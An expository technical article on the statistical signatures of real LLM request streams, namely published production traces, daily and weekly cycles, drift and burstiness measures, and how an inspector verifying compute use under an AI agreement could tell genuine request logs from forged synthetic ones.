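# Statistical signatures of real LLM request streams and the tests that expose synthetic ones

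## What a request stream is and which real ones have been published

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and writes a continuation. A service built on an LLM, such as a chatbot or coding assistant, receives a sequence of requests called its request stream. Each request has an arrival time, a prompt length and an output length. Companies often store the stream as a trace, usually without the text, and engineers replay traces to test new serving software.

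A trace could also serve as evidence. Suppose an agreement between states limits the training of new AI models but allows the use of existing ones. The operator of a data center tells an inspector that its chips answer users' requests, and hands over a record of those requests. The record might be genuine, or it might come from a synthetic generator, a program that produces an artificial stream from a statistical model or an old trace. An artificial stream that the operator presents as genuine is a forged stream. The inspector can judge whether the record is genuine only by comparing it with a reference set of genuine traces, so the judgment depends heavily on which traces have been published and what the publishers left out.

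### From arrival to last token

LLMs read and write in tokens, units of text that are often part of a word, and engineers measure lengths in tokens. In *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) print a sample record from a cluster at the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba. It describes a text request that arrived at 17:41:33.945 with 11,026 input tokens and received 312 output tokens.

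The server handles such a request in two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first output token. During decode, it generates the remaining tokens one by one, each with another pass through the model, until it emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. The sample record requires a prefill over 11,026 tokens and then 311 decode steps. During prefill, the model also computes intermediate results for every prompt token, which the server keeps in memory (the KV cache) because decode needs them. If a later prompt begins with the same tokens, the server can reuse those results instead of recomputing them. A prompt's prefix reuse is the share of it that repeats the start of an earlier prompt.

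In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) found that in a year-long production trace, the wait for the first token grows mainly with prompt length, while total duration depends on output length and barely on prompt length.

A program can send requests without a person typing each one. A coding agent, a program in which a model edits files and runs commands, sends the model a new request after nearly every command. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined 760.5 million model calls from GitHub Copilot's coding agent in the first week of June 2026 and found that the agent had started 87% of them itself. These calls still count as outside demand because a developer's instruction started each chain of calls.

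Training needs no such demand. The operator's own software feeds the model stored text in batches and adjusts the model's internal numbers after each one. Nobody is waiting for an answer, and the job would run equally well with the data center cut off from the internet. In reinforcement learning, however, the model writes many attempts at a task for a program to score, and that writing consists of prefill and decode, just as serving does. An instrument that only recognizes decode on a chip therefore cannot show whether anyone outside asked for the output. A record of who asked, and when, is more direct evidence.

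### What a record may hold

An inspector might get the server's own log or only watch the network link into the building. Encryption on that link hides the content of messages but not their timing, size in bytes, or the network addresses at both ends.

| Field | On the encrypted link | In the server's log |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival time | Visible, though many requests can share one connection | Exact |
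| Prompt length | Rough guess from bytes sent | Token count |
| Output length | Rough guess from bytes returned | Token count |
| Client | A network address, perhaps of a proxy | Account identifier |
| Session | Guess from address and timing | Only if the service assigns an identifier |
| Cached tokens | A hint in the delay before the first token | Token count |
| Text | Hidden | Possible, though publishers mostly remove it |

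A client here is one account or application that sends requests, whether for one person or thousands. A session is a series of requests in one conversation or one agent's task, and each request is a turn.

Prompt length is the least reliable of the outside guesses. Wang and colleagues describe how, in multi-turn chat, the serving system adds the earlier questions and answers to the front of each new message. A user may therefore send ten words over the link and cause a prefill of ten thousand tokens. Programs that call a model through an API commonly resend the whole history, so their byte counts are closer to the true prompt length.

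Even server logs can lack session identifiers. *SMetric* (2026), a study of agent traffic on Alibaba's platform, used requests without them and rebuilt the sessions offline. Nixon and colleagues also had to rebuild sessions, using a rule. For each new request, they search the user's ten most recent requests for those to the same model and endpoint whose prompt and output together are shorter than the new prompt, and treat the one closest in length as the previous turn. The rule is sensible, but its mistakes affect every session statistic from that trace.

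Cached tokens, the part of a prompt that the server took from memory, have a faint effect visible from outside the server. Among requests with similar prompts, Nixon and colleagues saw the first token arrive sooner when more of the prompt was cached, most clearly for long prompts. The number of cached tokens also depends on how much memory the operator sets aside and which machine gets the request, so it reflects the installation as well as the users.

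Where the data was recorded also affects what the token counts include. Liu and colleagues used telemetry from developers' editing programs, which leaves out reasoning tokens (text the model writes for itself before it answers). *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) used logs from developers' own computers, and its output counts include reasoning tokens. This difference in counting could by itself make output lengths differ between the two datasets.

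### The published traces

Most public traces come from cloud companies or from university groups working with them. Microsoft Azure released a sample of requests to two LLM services from November 2023 with the paper on Splitwise, a design that runs prefill and decode on separate machines. A longer sample from May 2024 accompanied DynamoLLM, a paper on energy use in LLM clusters. For *BurstGPT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) installed a logging engine at one regional provider that offers OpenAI's models through Azure. The Mooncake trace is a short extract from the system of the same name, which serves Kimi, the chatbot of the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

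Two of the entries come from Alibaba. The Qwen-Bailian traces include those from the study by Wang, Han and colleagues and others added later. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues analyzed billions of requests to twelve models on the company's cloud. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a global marketplace where customers choose among dozens of models. Nixon and colleagues published the largest trace. Their paper calls the source CompanyX, but two of its authors work at Chutes, a platform that runs public models and models its users upload, and the data files use the name Chutes.

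*The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) presents several of these alongside smaller collections. Two of the smaller collections also belong in the table: RAGPulse, from a service that looks up documents before it answers, and WildChat, one of the few whose text is public.

| Trace | Period | Size | Fields | Users | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure 2023 | 11 November 2023 | Sample of two services | Time, prompt and output tokens | Users of two Azure services | Microsoft Azure |
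| Azure 2024 | 10–19 May 2024 | One-week sample of two services | Time, prompt and output tokens | Users of Azure services | Microsoft Azure |
| BurstGPT | 213 days | 10.31 million requests | Time, model, chat or API, token counts; sessions for one part | Over 3,000 users of one regional provider | Wang and colleagues |
| Mooncake | 1 hour | 35,600 requests | Time, token counts, hashed content | Kimi chatbot users | Nixon and colleagues |
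| Qwen-Bailian | Four traces of 2 hours | About 270,000 requests | Relative time, token counts, type, turn, hashed content | Chat users, businesses, coding agents | Chen and colleagues |
| ServeGen | Four months in all | 3.54 billion requests studied | Fitted parameters in place of the log | Alibaba Cloud customers | Xiang and colleagues |
| FineServe | Four months | 1.48 billion requests | Time, model, token counts | Marketplace customers | Zhang and colleagues |
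| Chutes | 11 April 2025 – 12 April 2026 | 6.12 billion requests | Start and end time, model, client, machine, token counts, first-token delay, cached tokens | 314,970 accounts | Nixon and colleagues |
| TraceLab | September 2025 – June 2026 | 357,161 requests | Time, client, session, token counts, cached tokens, tool calls | 43 developers | Zhu and colleagues |
| RAGPulse | 42 days | 35,000 requests | Time, session, hashed content | Users of one service | Chen and colleagues |
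| WildChat | 13 months | 1.96 million requests | Time, session, full text | Public chatbot users | Chen and colleagues |

BurstGPT has grown to 10.31 million requests over 213 days. The comparison tables in ServeGen and FineServe still list it at 5.29 million over four months, so two papers that both report results "on BurstGPT" may have used different data. Despite its name, the trace is mostly API traffic, with 9.64 million requests through the API and only about 460,000 from conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4. The version with session identifiers has 232,000 requests by Chen and colleagues' count. The main file comes in a raw edition, which includes failed requests (recognizable by an output length of zero), and a cleaned edition without them. An inspector whose suspect log includes failures would want the raw edition.

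The ServeGen collection spans four months, but no workload in it covers more than a month, and several cover a week. One general-purpose model accounts for 2.1 billion of the 3.54 billion requests, and the smallest workload, for audio, has 420,000.

### What the publishers left out

Sampling is the commonest loss, and it does more harm than a smaller file would suggest. Take the index of dispersion, which is the variance of the number of arrivals in a time window divided by its mean. It equals 1 for a Poisson process of constant rate, where requests arrive independently of one another, and it is higher when they come in bursts. If a publisher keeps each request with probability p, at random, an index of D in the full stream becomes

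1 + p(D − 1)

in the sample. A violently bursty stream with D = 50 would show an index of 1.49 after the publisher kept one request in a hundred, and would look almost like a Poisson process. Sampling whole clients or whole sessions does less damage to the bursts inside them, but it loses the way clients add up. Nobody can work back to the full stream without knowing how the publisher drew the sample.

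Both Azure traces and the public part of Qwen-Bailian are samples. *Qwen Bailian Trace B*, a statistical summary of Qwen-Bailian's business trace, reports 172,800 requests in 2.000 hours, an average of exactly 24 per second. Real demand is unlikely to produce so round a figure, so somebody probably cut or thinned the log to a target size. Arrivals within the trace still vary, with a peak of 52 in one second. The trace is a doubtful reference for testing burstiness, although it is one of the few public records of business API traffic with any information about content.

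Mooncake's single hour and Qwen-Bailian's two-hour files are too short to contain a daily cycle. The Qwen-Bailian files also omit the hour of the day, because their times count from the start of the file. *Qwen Bailian Thinking*, the file for a reasoning model, has just 10,812 requests. For the original study, Wang, Han and colleagues collected one week of requests in December 2024 and another in February 2025. Their internal records included a user identifier, but the fields listed in *Qwen-Bailian Anonymous Dataset Overview* do not.

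Azure's three-column files also lack client identifiers, as do BurstGPT and FineServe. The Chutes trace is the main public source on how requests divide among clients in a large service, and ServeGen offers fitted client profiles as a substitute. However, the Chutes trace has no prompts or session identifiers, and the platform logged cached tokens only in the last two months of the year.

Published request streams almost always omit the text for privacy reasons. Microsoft Azure had no prompts to publish because, it says, customer privacy rules prevent it from seeing them. Alibaba's collector converted every four consecutive tokens into a number with a salted hash, a one-way scrambling that uses a secret value, and then renumbered the results. Two prompts with the same opening get the same opening numbers, so researchers can measure prefix reuse without seeing the text. The public files use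 blocks of 16 tokens. RAGPulse uses blocks of 512, so shared openings shorter than one block can't be detected, as Chen and colleagues point out.

Xiang and colleagues released ServeGen as a generator with parameters fitted to Alibaba's clients, rather than as a thinned log, and the company kept the requests themselves. ServeGen's output therefore lacks any property of the original traffic that the model does not represent, and a detector that used this output as its example of real traffic would be comparing synthetic streams with synthetic streams. Microsoft seems set to do the same. In *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) studied more than 121 million model calls from four Microsoft 365 applications. They concluded that they could not share the data without risk to clients' confidentiality, and they plan to publish a generator.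 Liu and colleagues do intend to release a sanitized part of the Copilot data, which would be a gain because it covers 3.2 million users, all in the United States.

None of the traces in the table comes from the chat service of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Some other leading developers are represented, since Mooncake's requests come from Kimi and one Qwen-Bailian file comes from Alibaba's own chatbot and apps. Two traces include OpenAI's or Anthropic's models but were collected outside those companies. BurstGPT recorded use of OpenAI's models through a regional provider, and TraceLab recorded 43 developers' use of both companies' coding agents. Anthropic (2026) has published hourly and daily patterns of Claude use, based on a continuous sample of conversations, but one cannot compute the gap between two requests from these summaries. An inspector at one of the three companies would therefore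 have to rely on traces from smaller or different services, or on earlier records from the same operator, even though the operator's honesty is in question.

### Measuring how far apart two traces are

Comparing a suspect stream with a reference set requires a number for "how different". The usual starting point is the cumulative distribution function (CDF). For any value x, the CDF F(x) is the share of observations that are at most x. If 60% of prompts have 400 tokens or fewer, then F(400) = 0.6. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance between two samples is the largest vertical gap between their CDFs:

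KS = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

It runs from 0, where the two curves coincide, to 1, where the samples do not overlap at all.

Suppose five prompts from one stream have lengths of 100, 200, 400, 800 and 6,000 tokens, and five from another have lengths of 300, 400, 500, 600 and 700. At 200 tokens, the first CDF is 0.4 and the second is 0. At 500, both are 0.6. At 700, the first is still 0.6 and the second is 1. The KS distance is the largest gap between the two CDFs, which is 0.4 here.

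A distance of 0.4 proves nothing with five prompts on each side, because two samples of five from the same source would differ by at least that much about 87% of the time. With large samples, the test can detect differences too small to matter. For two samples of sizes n and m, the KS test rejects a common source at the 5% level when the distance exceeds roughly 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)), which is about 0.002 for a million requests on each side. Two genuine days from one service could easily differ by more. The formula also assumes independent observations, and turns of one conversation are hardly independent. Xiang and colleagues used a one-sample version of the test, which measures the gap between data and a theoretical curve, on the times between requests. Every candidate curve failed, as is common with large samples, so they used the test only to rank the candidates. It is more useful for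 an inspector to compare the suspect stream's distance from the reference traces with the genuine traces' distances from each other.

The KS distance depends only on the share of prompts above each length, not on how far above it they are. If the 6,000-token prompt in the example had 60,000 tokens instead, the distance would still be 0.4. Zhang and colleagues, who apply the KS distance to the number of requests per second in neighboring five-minute windows, therefore also report the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average amount by which the values of one sample would have to move to turn it into the other. In the example it is 1,200 tokens, and with the longer prompt it rises to 12,000. Both measures ignore order, so randomly shuffling the prompt lengths of a genuine trace leaves each distance from the original at exactly 0, even though the shuffling breaks up every conversation in the trace.

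## Daily and weekly rhythm, and change over months

The coarsest pattern in a request stream follows the time of day. People use LLMs while they are awake, and many use them for work, so requests are more frequent at some hours than at others. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the common view that a training run keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, whereas the load from answering requests follows users' activity and has pronounced daily and weekly patterns. Many published traces show a daily cycle, but at least one large genuine trace does not, so the lack of a cycle doesn't prove that a trace is synthetic.

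### Separating a cycle from a drift

The rate of a stream, λ(t), is the number of requests one would expect per hour at time t. Nobody observes it directly. An analyst counts the arrivals in each hour and treats the counts as noisy estimates. Over several months, a reasonable model is

λ(t) = m(t) × c(t)

where c(t) is a cycle that repeats every 168 hours (one week) and averages 1, and m(t) is the level of traffic. A lasting change in m is drift. The model multiplies the two because a service that doubles its users will probably double its traffic at night as well as in the afternoon.

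To separate the weekly cycle from the underlying level, the analyst first averages the hourly counts over a sliding window of exactly 168 hours. Each window contains every hour of the week once, so the cycle averages out and the level remains. The analyst then divides each count by the level and averages the results for each hour of the week, such as all the Mondays at 9:00. These 168 averages describe the cycle. This method needs several weeks of data, because with only one week the analyst can't tell whether a quiet Saturday is part of the cycle or the start of a decline.

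Autocorrelation is a quicker check. It is the correlation between the series of hourly counts and the same series shifted by some number of hours. A daily cycle produces a high value at a shift of 24 hours and a low or negative one at 12. Drift alone raises the values at all short shifts, so a high value at 24 hours is weak evidence of a daily cycle unless the value at 12 is lower. If weekends are quiet, the value at 168 hours should exceed the value at 24, because two in seven 24-hour comparisons compare a weekday with a weekend day.

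The third method is a spectrum, which breaks the series into sine waves and plots the strength of each. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, used one on a related question. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for almost three months and looked for rhythms in its scores. They suspected that busy servers might give worse answers, though they measured only the scores and not the load. Their reasoning about the spectrum carries over to request counts. If a weekly wave modulates a daily one, then

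cos(2πt/24) × cos(2πt/168) = ½ cos(2πt/28) + ½ cos(2πt/21)

with t in hours, so the interaction appears as two "sidebands" at periods of 28 and 21 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff found one peak at 21.0 hours, another at 30.9 hours, which they put down to coarse resolution, and none at 24.

The daily cycle in a request stream normally weakens at the weekend without reversing, which should add sidebands to the 24-hour peak in its spectrum. For example, a sine-shaped daily cycle that runs from Monday to Friday and goes flat on Saturday and Sunday has a strong peak at 24 hours, with sidebands at 21 and 28 hours that have about 35% of that peak's amplitude. Real daily cycles aren't perfect sine waves, so they also produce peaks at 12 and 8 hours. Distinguishing the 24-hour peak from the 28-hour sideband takes at least a week of data, and preferably many weeks.

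### Traces that follow the working day

Alibaba's traffic fits the common view that load follows a daily cycle. Xiang and colleagues computed request rates in five-minute windows and found that load peaked in the afternoon and fell steeply in the early morning, with the most extreme swing in a code-completion model. They plotted a full week for the general-purpose models but only one day for the specialized ones, so there is less evidence that the code-completion pattern repeats.

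*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the daily pattern in more detail, using a sample of traffic from a second Chinese source, AI Ping, in the last quarter of 2025. AI Ping routes API calls to competing hosts of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Requests were lowest around 6–8 AM Beijing time and highest around 3–4 PM, followed by an evening plateau. The number of active users rose again around 9–11 PM without a matching rise in requests, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that late-evening users make fewer calls each. Weekday traffic had sharper peaks than weekend traffic, perhaps because batch jobs and automated workflows run on workdays.

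Nixon and colleagues found that traffic on the Chutes platform was heaviest in the afternoon and evening UTC, especially on weekdays, and lighter overnight and at weekends. This pattern lasted the whole year. These hours would fit users in Europe and the Americas, but the trace has no location field to confirm it.

The best numbers come from Azure's week-long sample of May 2024. Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DynamoLLM*, measured the load of its two services in tokens per second:

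| Azure service | Peak ÷ average | Peak ÷ valley | Valley ÷ average (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 1.7 | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| Coding | 2.8 | 34.6 | 0.08 |

Coding load peaks at well over twice its average, which is the most a sine wave can reach without dropping below zero. The load is concentrated in weekday working hours and nearly vanishes at other times. Conversation load still runs at half its average in its quietest period. These ratios are for tokens, and the ratios for requests would differ if the number of tokens per request also changed during the day. A shorter averaging window would show higher peaks and deeper valleys.

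*DualScale* (2026), a paper on energy-efficient serving, measures how much the request rate in the seven-day Azure trace varies between windows of equal width, for widths from 0.1 to 10,000 seconds. For a Poisson process with a constant rate, this variation shrinks as the windows widen. If the variance is divided by the squared mean, as is usual in such plots, a constant-rate Poisson stream of ten requests per second would score 0.0001 with 1,000-second windows. The Azure trace levels off at about 0.7 for windows between 1,000 and 10,000 seconds, which *DualScale* attributes to daily load cycles. Wide windows alone are therefore enough to distinguish this trace from a constant-rate simulation, without specifying the shape of the cycle.

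In the BurstGPT trace, Wang and colleagues found that chat requests peak on weekdays and in working hours and fall at night, while API requests come in irregular, dense batches with no regular daily or weekly pattern. They suggest that programs submitted those batches. Sparse data cannot explain the missing cycle, because the API stream for ChatGPT averaged 0.21 requests per second, about eleven times the chat stream's 0.019. Since API traffic dominates the trace, a test of the whole file mostly measures the aperiodic part.

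A daily cycle is typical of requests from people and from programs that people start during their working day. A service that sells API access to businesses could have genuine customers and little daily rhythm, even if it doesn't operate globally.

### How time zones can cancel the day

FineServe, the trace from a global marketplace, fits the expected daily rhythm least well. Zhang and colleagues saw no pronounced daily pattern in its request volume and attribute this to the platform's worldwide coverage.

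The arithmetic supports that explanation. Suppose three regions, eight hours apart, each send an average of 100 requests per second and each have a sine-shaped day that swings 60% above and below the average:

A(t) = 100 × [1 + 0.6 cos(2πt/24)]
B(t) = 100 × [1 + 0.6 cos(2π(t − 8)/24)]
C(t) = 100 × [1 + 0.6 cos(2π(t − 16)/24)]

Each region's traffic ranges from 40 to 160 requests per second. At t = 0, region A sends 160 and the other two send 70 each, for a total of 300. At t = 4, A and B send 130 each and C sends 40, which is also 300. The total stays constant because the three cosines are a third of a cycle apart and always sum to zero.

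Now give each region's day a more realistic shape by adding a smaller wave with a period of eight hours, 0.1 cos(2πt/8), inside the brackets. Moving this wave by eight hours moves it by one full period, so it is in step in all three regions. The total becomes

300 × [1 + 0.1 cos(2πt/8)]

and swings between 270 and 330 three times a day. A 12-hour wave would cancel, as the 24-hour wave did. With three equal regions at this spacing, only periods of 8 hours, 4 hours and other whole fractions of 8 survive. An analyst who checks the autocorrelation at 24 hours would still find this rhythm, because an 8-hour wave also repeats every 24, but would misjudge its cause without checking at 8.

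Combining regions barely weakens the weekly cycle, because weekends fall on nearly the same days in most of the world and an eight-hour shift is small against a 168-hour week. For a weekly sine wave, the three regions together keep 97% of the amplitude. A global stream with a flat daily cycle should therefore still have a visible weekend dip if people in offices send much of it, which makes the dip a better signature to look for than a daily cycle in a trace such as FineServe.

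Regional swings cancel completely only if the regions have equal shares of the traffic. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the total keeps a 24-hour swing of about 16%, compared with 60% in each region. Xia, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *SkyLB*, found a swing of similar size in real data when they compared hourly load across five regions in part of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The variation within single regions, apparently the ratio of the busiest hour to the quietest, ranged from 2.88 to 32.64. It fell to 1.29 when they added the regions together.

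A ratio of 1.29 looks flat on a plot but is easy to measure. If N requests arrive as a Poisson process of constant rate over a whole number of days, chance alone produces an apparent 24-hour swing of about 2/√N. For a million requests that is 0.2%, so a true swing of 1% would stand out. Real traffic is burstier than Poisson, and if the day-to-day noise has 100 times the Poisson variance, the chance swing grows tenfold to 2%. A ratio of 1.29 implies a 13% swing, which would still be easy to detect. Zhang and colleagues reported "no pronounced pattern" based on plots of the weekly and daily distribution, which could hide a cycle of several percent. They also found a clear daily pattern in the burstiness of the same traffic.

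Operators also have a commercial reason to flatten the load on each site. Xia and colleagues designed SkyLB to send requests from overloaded regions to regions with spare capacity. They estimate that reserving enough machines for the global peak would cost 40.5% less than reserving enough for each region's own peak. An inspector at one site therefore sees a request stream that depends on the routing software as well as on users. To save money, a company could send a constant volume of traffic to that site and let other sites absorb the daily swing.

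### Drift over months

The Chutes trace is the best public evidence on drift because it is complete and covers a year. Nixon and colleagues report that daily requests rose through mid-2025, peaked in late summer and fall, and declined into early 2026. One year of data cannot show whether this was a one-off boom or part of a yearly cycle, just as one week cannot establish a weekly cycle. Daily tokens instead grew quickly at the start, stayed high for much of the year, and dropped more sharply than requests near the end.

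The mix of models also changed. Two DeepSeek models, V3-0324 and R1, dominated the early months and then lost share to newer models such as Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The number of models in use on a given day grew from fewer than 100 to more than 400 before settling somewhat lower, and models outside the leading group took a growing share of requests. But older models can stay in use. In the AI Ping sample, Li and colleagues still saw substantial traffic to Qwen2.5-72B after its successors had come out, plausibly because companies had already tested their applications with it.

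Output lengths changed most. The median output on Chutes fell from a few hundred tokens early in the trace to below one hundred near the end, while the median prompt stayed in the thousands. A detector trained on Chutes traffic from spring 2025 could therefore flag genuine Chutes traffic from spring 2026 as abnormal. The fall doesn't mean that every user came to want shorter answers, because the monthly medians count requests and heavy users dominate them. When Nixon and colleagues grouped users by the date they joined and took one median per user, output length changed less.

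Over two months, the request rate for one popular DeepSeek model on the platform stayed roughly level, while the number of tokens it processed per hour declined. Checking request counts alone would not have revealed that decline.

*AGFT* (2025), a paper on adjusting chip speed to save energy, reports a drastic change in the mix of request types between Azure's 2023 and 2024 samples and describes it as one year's evolution. By Microsoft's dates, the samples are six months apart, and the earlier one covers a single day. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation, since Stojkovic and colleagues saw the mix of short and long requests change within one week. Detecting drift takes many repeated measurements, because a comparison of two samples cannot separate drift from daily and weekly cycles. It also takes standard errors that allow for neighboring measurements resembling each other, which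 Tschisgale and Wulff used when they tested their GPT-4o scores for a trend. Ordinary standard errors would make random wandering in a request stream look like a significant trend.

### How much a genuine stream differs from itself

Streams also change over minutes, and Zhang and colleagues measured by how much. They grouped the FineServe traffic by model type and size, then cut each group's stream into five-minute windows of 300 per-second request counts. They then computed the KS and Wasserstein-1 distances between consecutive windows.

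The largest distances came from small dense models, which here have fewer than 10 billion parameters and use all of them for every token. Their KS distances were large, with a heavy upper tail, and their Wasserstein distances spanned orders of magnitude. Both measures were lower for larger dense models, and consistently low for mixture-of-experts models with over 100 billion parameters, which use only part of the network for each token. Zhang and colleagues explain that small models are cheap and fast, so they attract many kinds of application and demand for them fluctuates more.

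Traffic volume may also explain part of it. Suppose the rate of Poisson arrivals rises by 20% from one window to the next. A rise from 10 to 12 requests per second gives an expected KS distance of about 0.24 and a Wasserstein distance of 2. A rise from 1,000 to 1,200 gives a Wasserstein distance of 200 and a KS distance of almost 1, because random scatter is small relative to the mean at high volume and the two sets of counts hardly overlap. The small dense models were the only group in which several requests often arrived in the same millisecond, which suggests that they were also the busiest. An inspector should compare window-to-window distances only between streams of similar volume, or rescale the streams first.

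These distances between adjacent windows barely reflect slow change, although Zhang and colleagues present them as a measure of long-term shifts. A stream that doubles in six months grows by about 0.001% per five-minute window. Even the daily cycle in the three-region example moves a region's rate by at most about 1.4% of its average in five minutes. The distances mostly measure short-run unevenness, which is still useful for setting the minimum difference to expect within real traffic. Two windows of 300 independent counts from an unchanging source would exceed a KS distance of 0.11 only about 5% of the time, but real traffic can far exceed that within minutes. A suspect stream that differs from a reference trace by 0.3 may therefore be no further from it than two windows of the trace are from each other. To allow for cycles and drift, an inspector would need to make the same comparison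 at gaps of a day, a week and several months.

### Rhythm as evidence

Daily and weekly patterns are easy to forge. ServeGen lets its user set the total request rate as a function of time, and replaying an old trace preserves its original pattern. A plausible rhythm therefore rules out only careless forgeries, such as those with a constant request rate.

The rhythm is more informative when the operator has said who the users are. A service for European office workers should be quiet during the European night and at weekends, and its peak should move by an hour in UTC when European clocks change. The peak for users in Beijing should not move, because China keeps the same time all year. Traffic from each country should dip on its public holidays. A forger can look up all of this, but has to get it right across months of records, some of which the inspector may already hold.

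Prompt and output lengths also vary with the time of day. For one of Alibaba's general-purpose models, Xiang and colleagues found that the average prompt was 13% longer in the afternoon than at midnight, while the average output was 18% shorter. A synthetic stream that combines a realistic rate curve with one fixed distribution of lengths would lack this shift. The late-evening gap between active users and requests in the AI Ping data is a similar time-of-day pattern, visible only in a log with client identifiers.

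If the record shows no daily cycle, the inspector can ask the operator to split it by region and by type of use. Chat traffic from a single region should show a cycle, with quiet hours at local night. The split depends on accurate location data, and Li and colleagues warn that a recorded region may reflect where an account is registered or where a request entered the network, rather than where the user is. If every part is still flat, the traffic might be automated API use like BurstGPT's, and the inspector would need a test that doesn't rely on time of day.

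## Bursts: how unevenly requests arrive

Some genuine streams have no daily cycle, so an inspector also needs evidence from shorter periods. Within an hour or a minute, researchers have mostly studied burstiness, the tendency of requests to arrive in clumps separated by quiet spells. Two of the common measures of burstiness can rank the same pair of streams in opposite orders.

### The Poisson baseline

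The usual baseline is the Poisson process. In any very short interval dt, a request arrives with probability λ × dt, where λ is the average rate, regardless of earlier arrivals. If λ is constant, the number of requests in a window of length T has mean and variance both equal to λT, so the index of dispersion is 1 for windows of every length.

The inter-arrival time (IAT) is the time between one request and the next. In a Poisson process, IATs follow an exponential distribution, so their coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 1. Researchers call a stream bursty when the CV of its IATs is above 1. A CV below 1 means that requests are more evenly spaced than in a Poisson process, as when a program sends one every second.

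If thousands of people use a service independently and each sends a tiny share of the requests, the combined stream is close to Poisson over short periods, even if each person's requests come in clumps. The approximation fails when one program submits hundreds of requests at once, or when an outside event prompts many users to act together.

Simulators produce Poisson arrivals too, because assuming them simplifies the mathematics of queues. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) also defends the assumption on the practical ground that the mean rate is the only arrival statistic a controller can measure continuously with little overhead. An inspector can't tell from Poisson arrivals alone whether a log came from many independent people or from a simulator's default setting.

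### The Gamma model

To represent bursts, engineers usually replace the exponential distribution with a Gamma distribution, which has a shape α and a scale β. Its mean is αβ and its standard deviation is √α × β, so

CV = (√α × β) / (αβ) = 1/√α

With α = 1, the Gamma distribution is the exponential one. A smaller α gives more very short gaps and more very long ones.

A stream of ten requests per second has a mean gap of 100 milliseconds (ms). If α = 0.25, the scale must be 400 ms, so the standard deviation is 0.5 × 400 = 200 ms and the CV is 2.

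| Gaps at ten requests per second | Poisson (α = 1) | Gamma (α = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Median | 69 ms | 17 ms |
| Share shorter than 1 ms | 1% | 25% |
| Share longer than 500 ms | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| CV | 1 | 2 |

*Astrolabe* (2025), a paper on sharing load between servers, simulates bursty traffic using Gamma arrivals with α from 0.25 to 2. *EAServe* (2026) measured the effect of such bursts on a server running a model for images and text. At two requests per second, raising the CV from 1 to 2 cut throughput by only 3%, but the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 16.5 seconds for their first token instead of 10.2. First-token delays in a log are therefore indirect evidence of bursts, and they should be consistent with the arrival times.

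A model can match the CV of the gaps and still have the wrong mix of short and long ones. The usual Gamma model also draws each gap independently, so a long gap doesn't make the next one any more likely to be long.

### Measures that are easy to confuse

Papers compute the coefficient of variation (CV) from different data. For BurstGPT, ServeGen and the Chutes trace, researchers used the CV of inter-arrival times (IATs). In FineServe, Zhang and colleagues used the CV of the number of requests per second. In a Poisson stream that averages m requests per second, the CV of IATs is always 1, but the CV of per-second counts is 1/√m, which is 1 at one request per second and 0.1 at a hundred. A count CV of 0.5 would therefore be much steadier than Poisson at one request per second, but much burstier than Poisson at a hundred.

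Neither CV depends on the order of the data. Zhang and colleagues therefore added the mean squared successive difference (MSSD). If x₁, x₂, … are the counts in T successive seconds, then

MSSD = [(x₂ − x₁)² + (x₃ − x₂)² + … + (x_T − x_{T−1})²] / (T − 1)

Suppose stream A receives 2, 18, 2, 18, 2, 18, 2 and 18 requests in eight successive seconds, while stream B receives 2, 2, 2, 2, 18, 18, 18 and 18.

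| Measure | Stream A | Stream B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per second | 10 | 10 |
| CV of per-second counts | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Index of dispersion, one-second windows | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Index of dispersion, two-second windows | 0 | 12.8 |
| MSSD | 256 | 37 |

A is seven times as uneven as B by the MSSD. But in two-second windows, A is perfectly regular, with 20 requests in each, and B is burstier than before.

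In FineServe, small dense models had a low count CV and a high MSSD, and large mixture-of-experts models had the reverse. Zhang and colleagues concluded that demand for the small models fluctuates quickly but mildly, while demand for the large ones comes in slower, bigger bursts. A difference in volume could produce much of the same contrast, and the small dense models were probably the busiest group. The MSSD of Poisson counts averages twice the mean count, so a Poisson stream of 100 requests per second has a count CV of 0.1 and an MSSD of 200, while one of 4 requests per second has a CV of 0.5 and an MSSD of 8.

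Dividing the MSSD by the variance of the counts removes most of this effect. The ratio is about 2 if the seconds come in random order, and lower if busy seconds tend to follow busy seconds. It is 4 for stream A and 0.57 for stream B.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of each hour's traffic fell in its busiest 5% of seconds. The share was about 9.5% for the least bursty group and reached 15–18% in some hours for the small dense models. The share also depends on volume. A Poisson stream of six requests per second would have a share of 9.6%, and would reach 15–18% by chance only if its rate fell to slightly above one per second. If the small dense models were as busy as they seem, their higher share reflects real bursts.

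### Burstiness in production traces

Xiang and colleagues tested how well the exponential, Gamma and Weibull distributions fit inter-arrival times in 20-minute windows of Alibaba's traffic. The Weibull, like the Gamma, has two parameters and can represent bursts. The Gamma was best for the largest general-purpose model and the Weibull for the medium-sized one, while the exponential was a good fit for the smallest.

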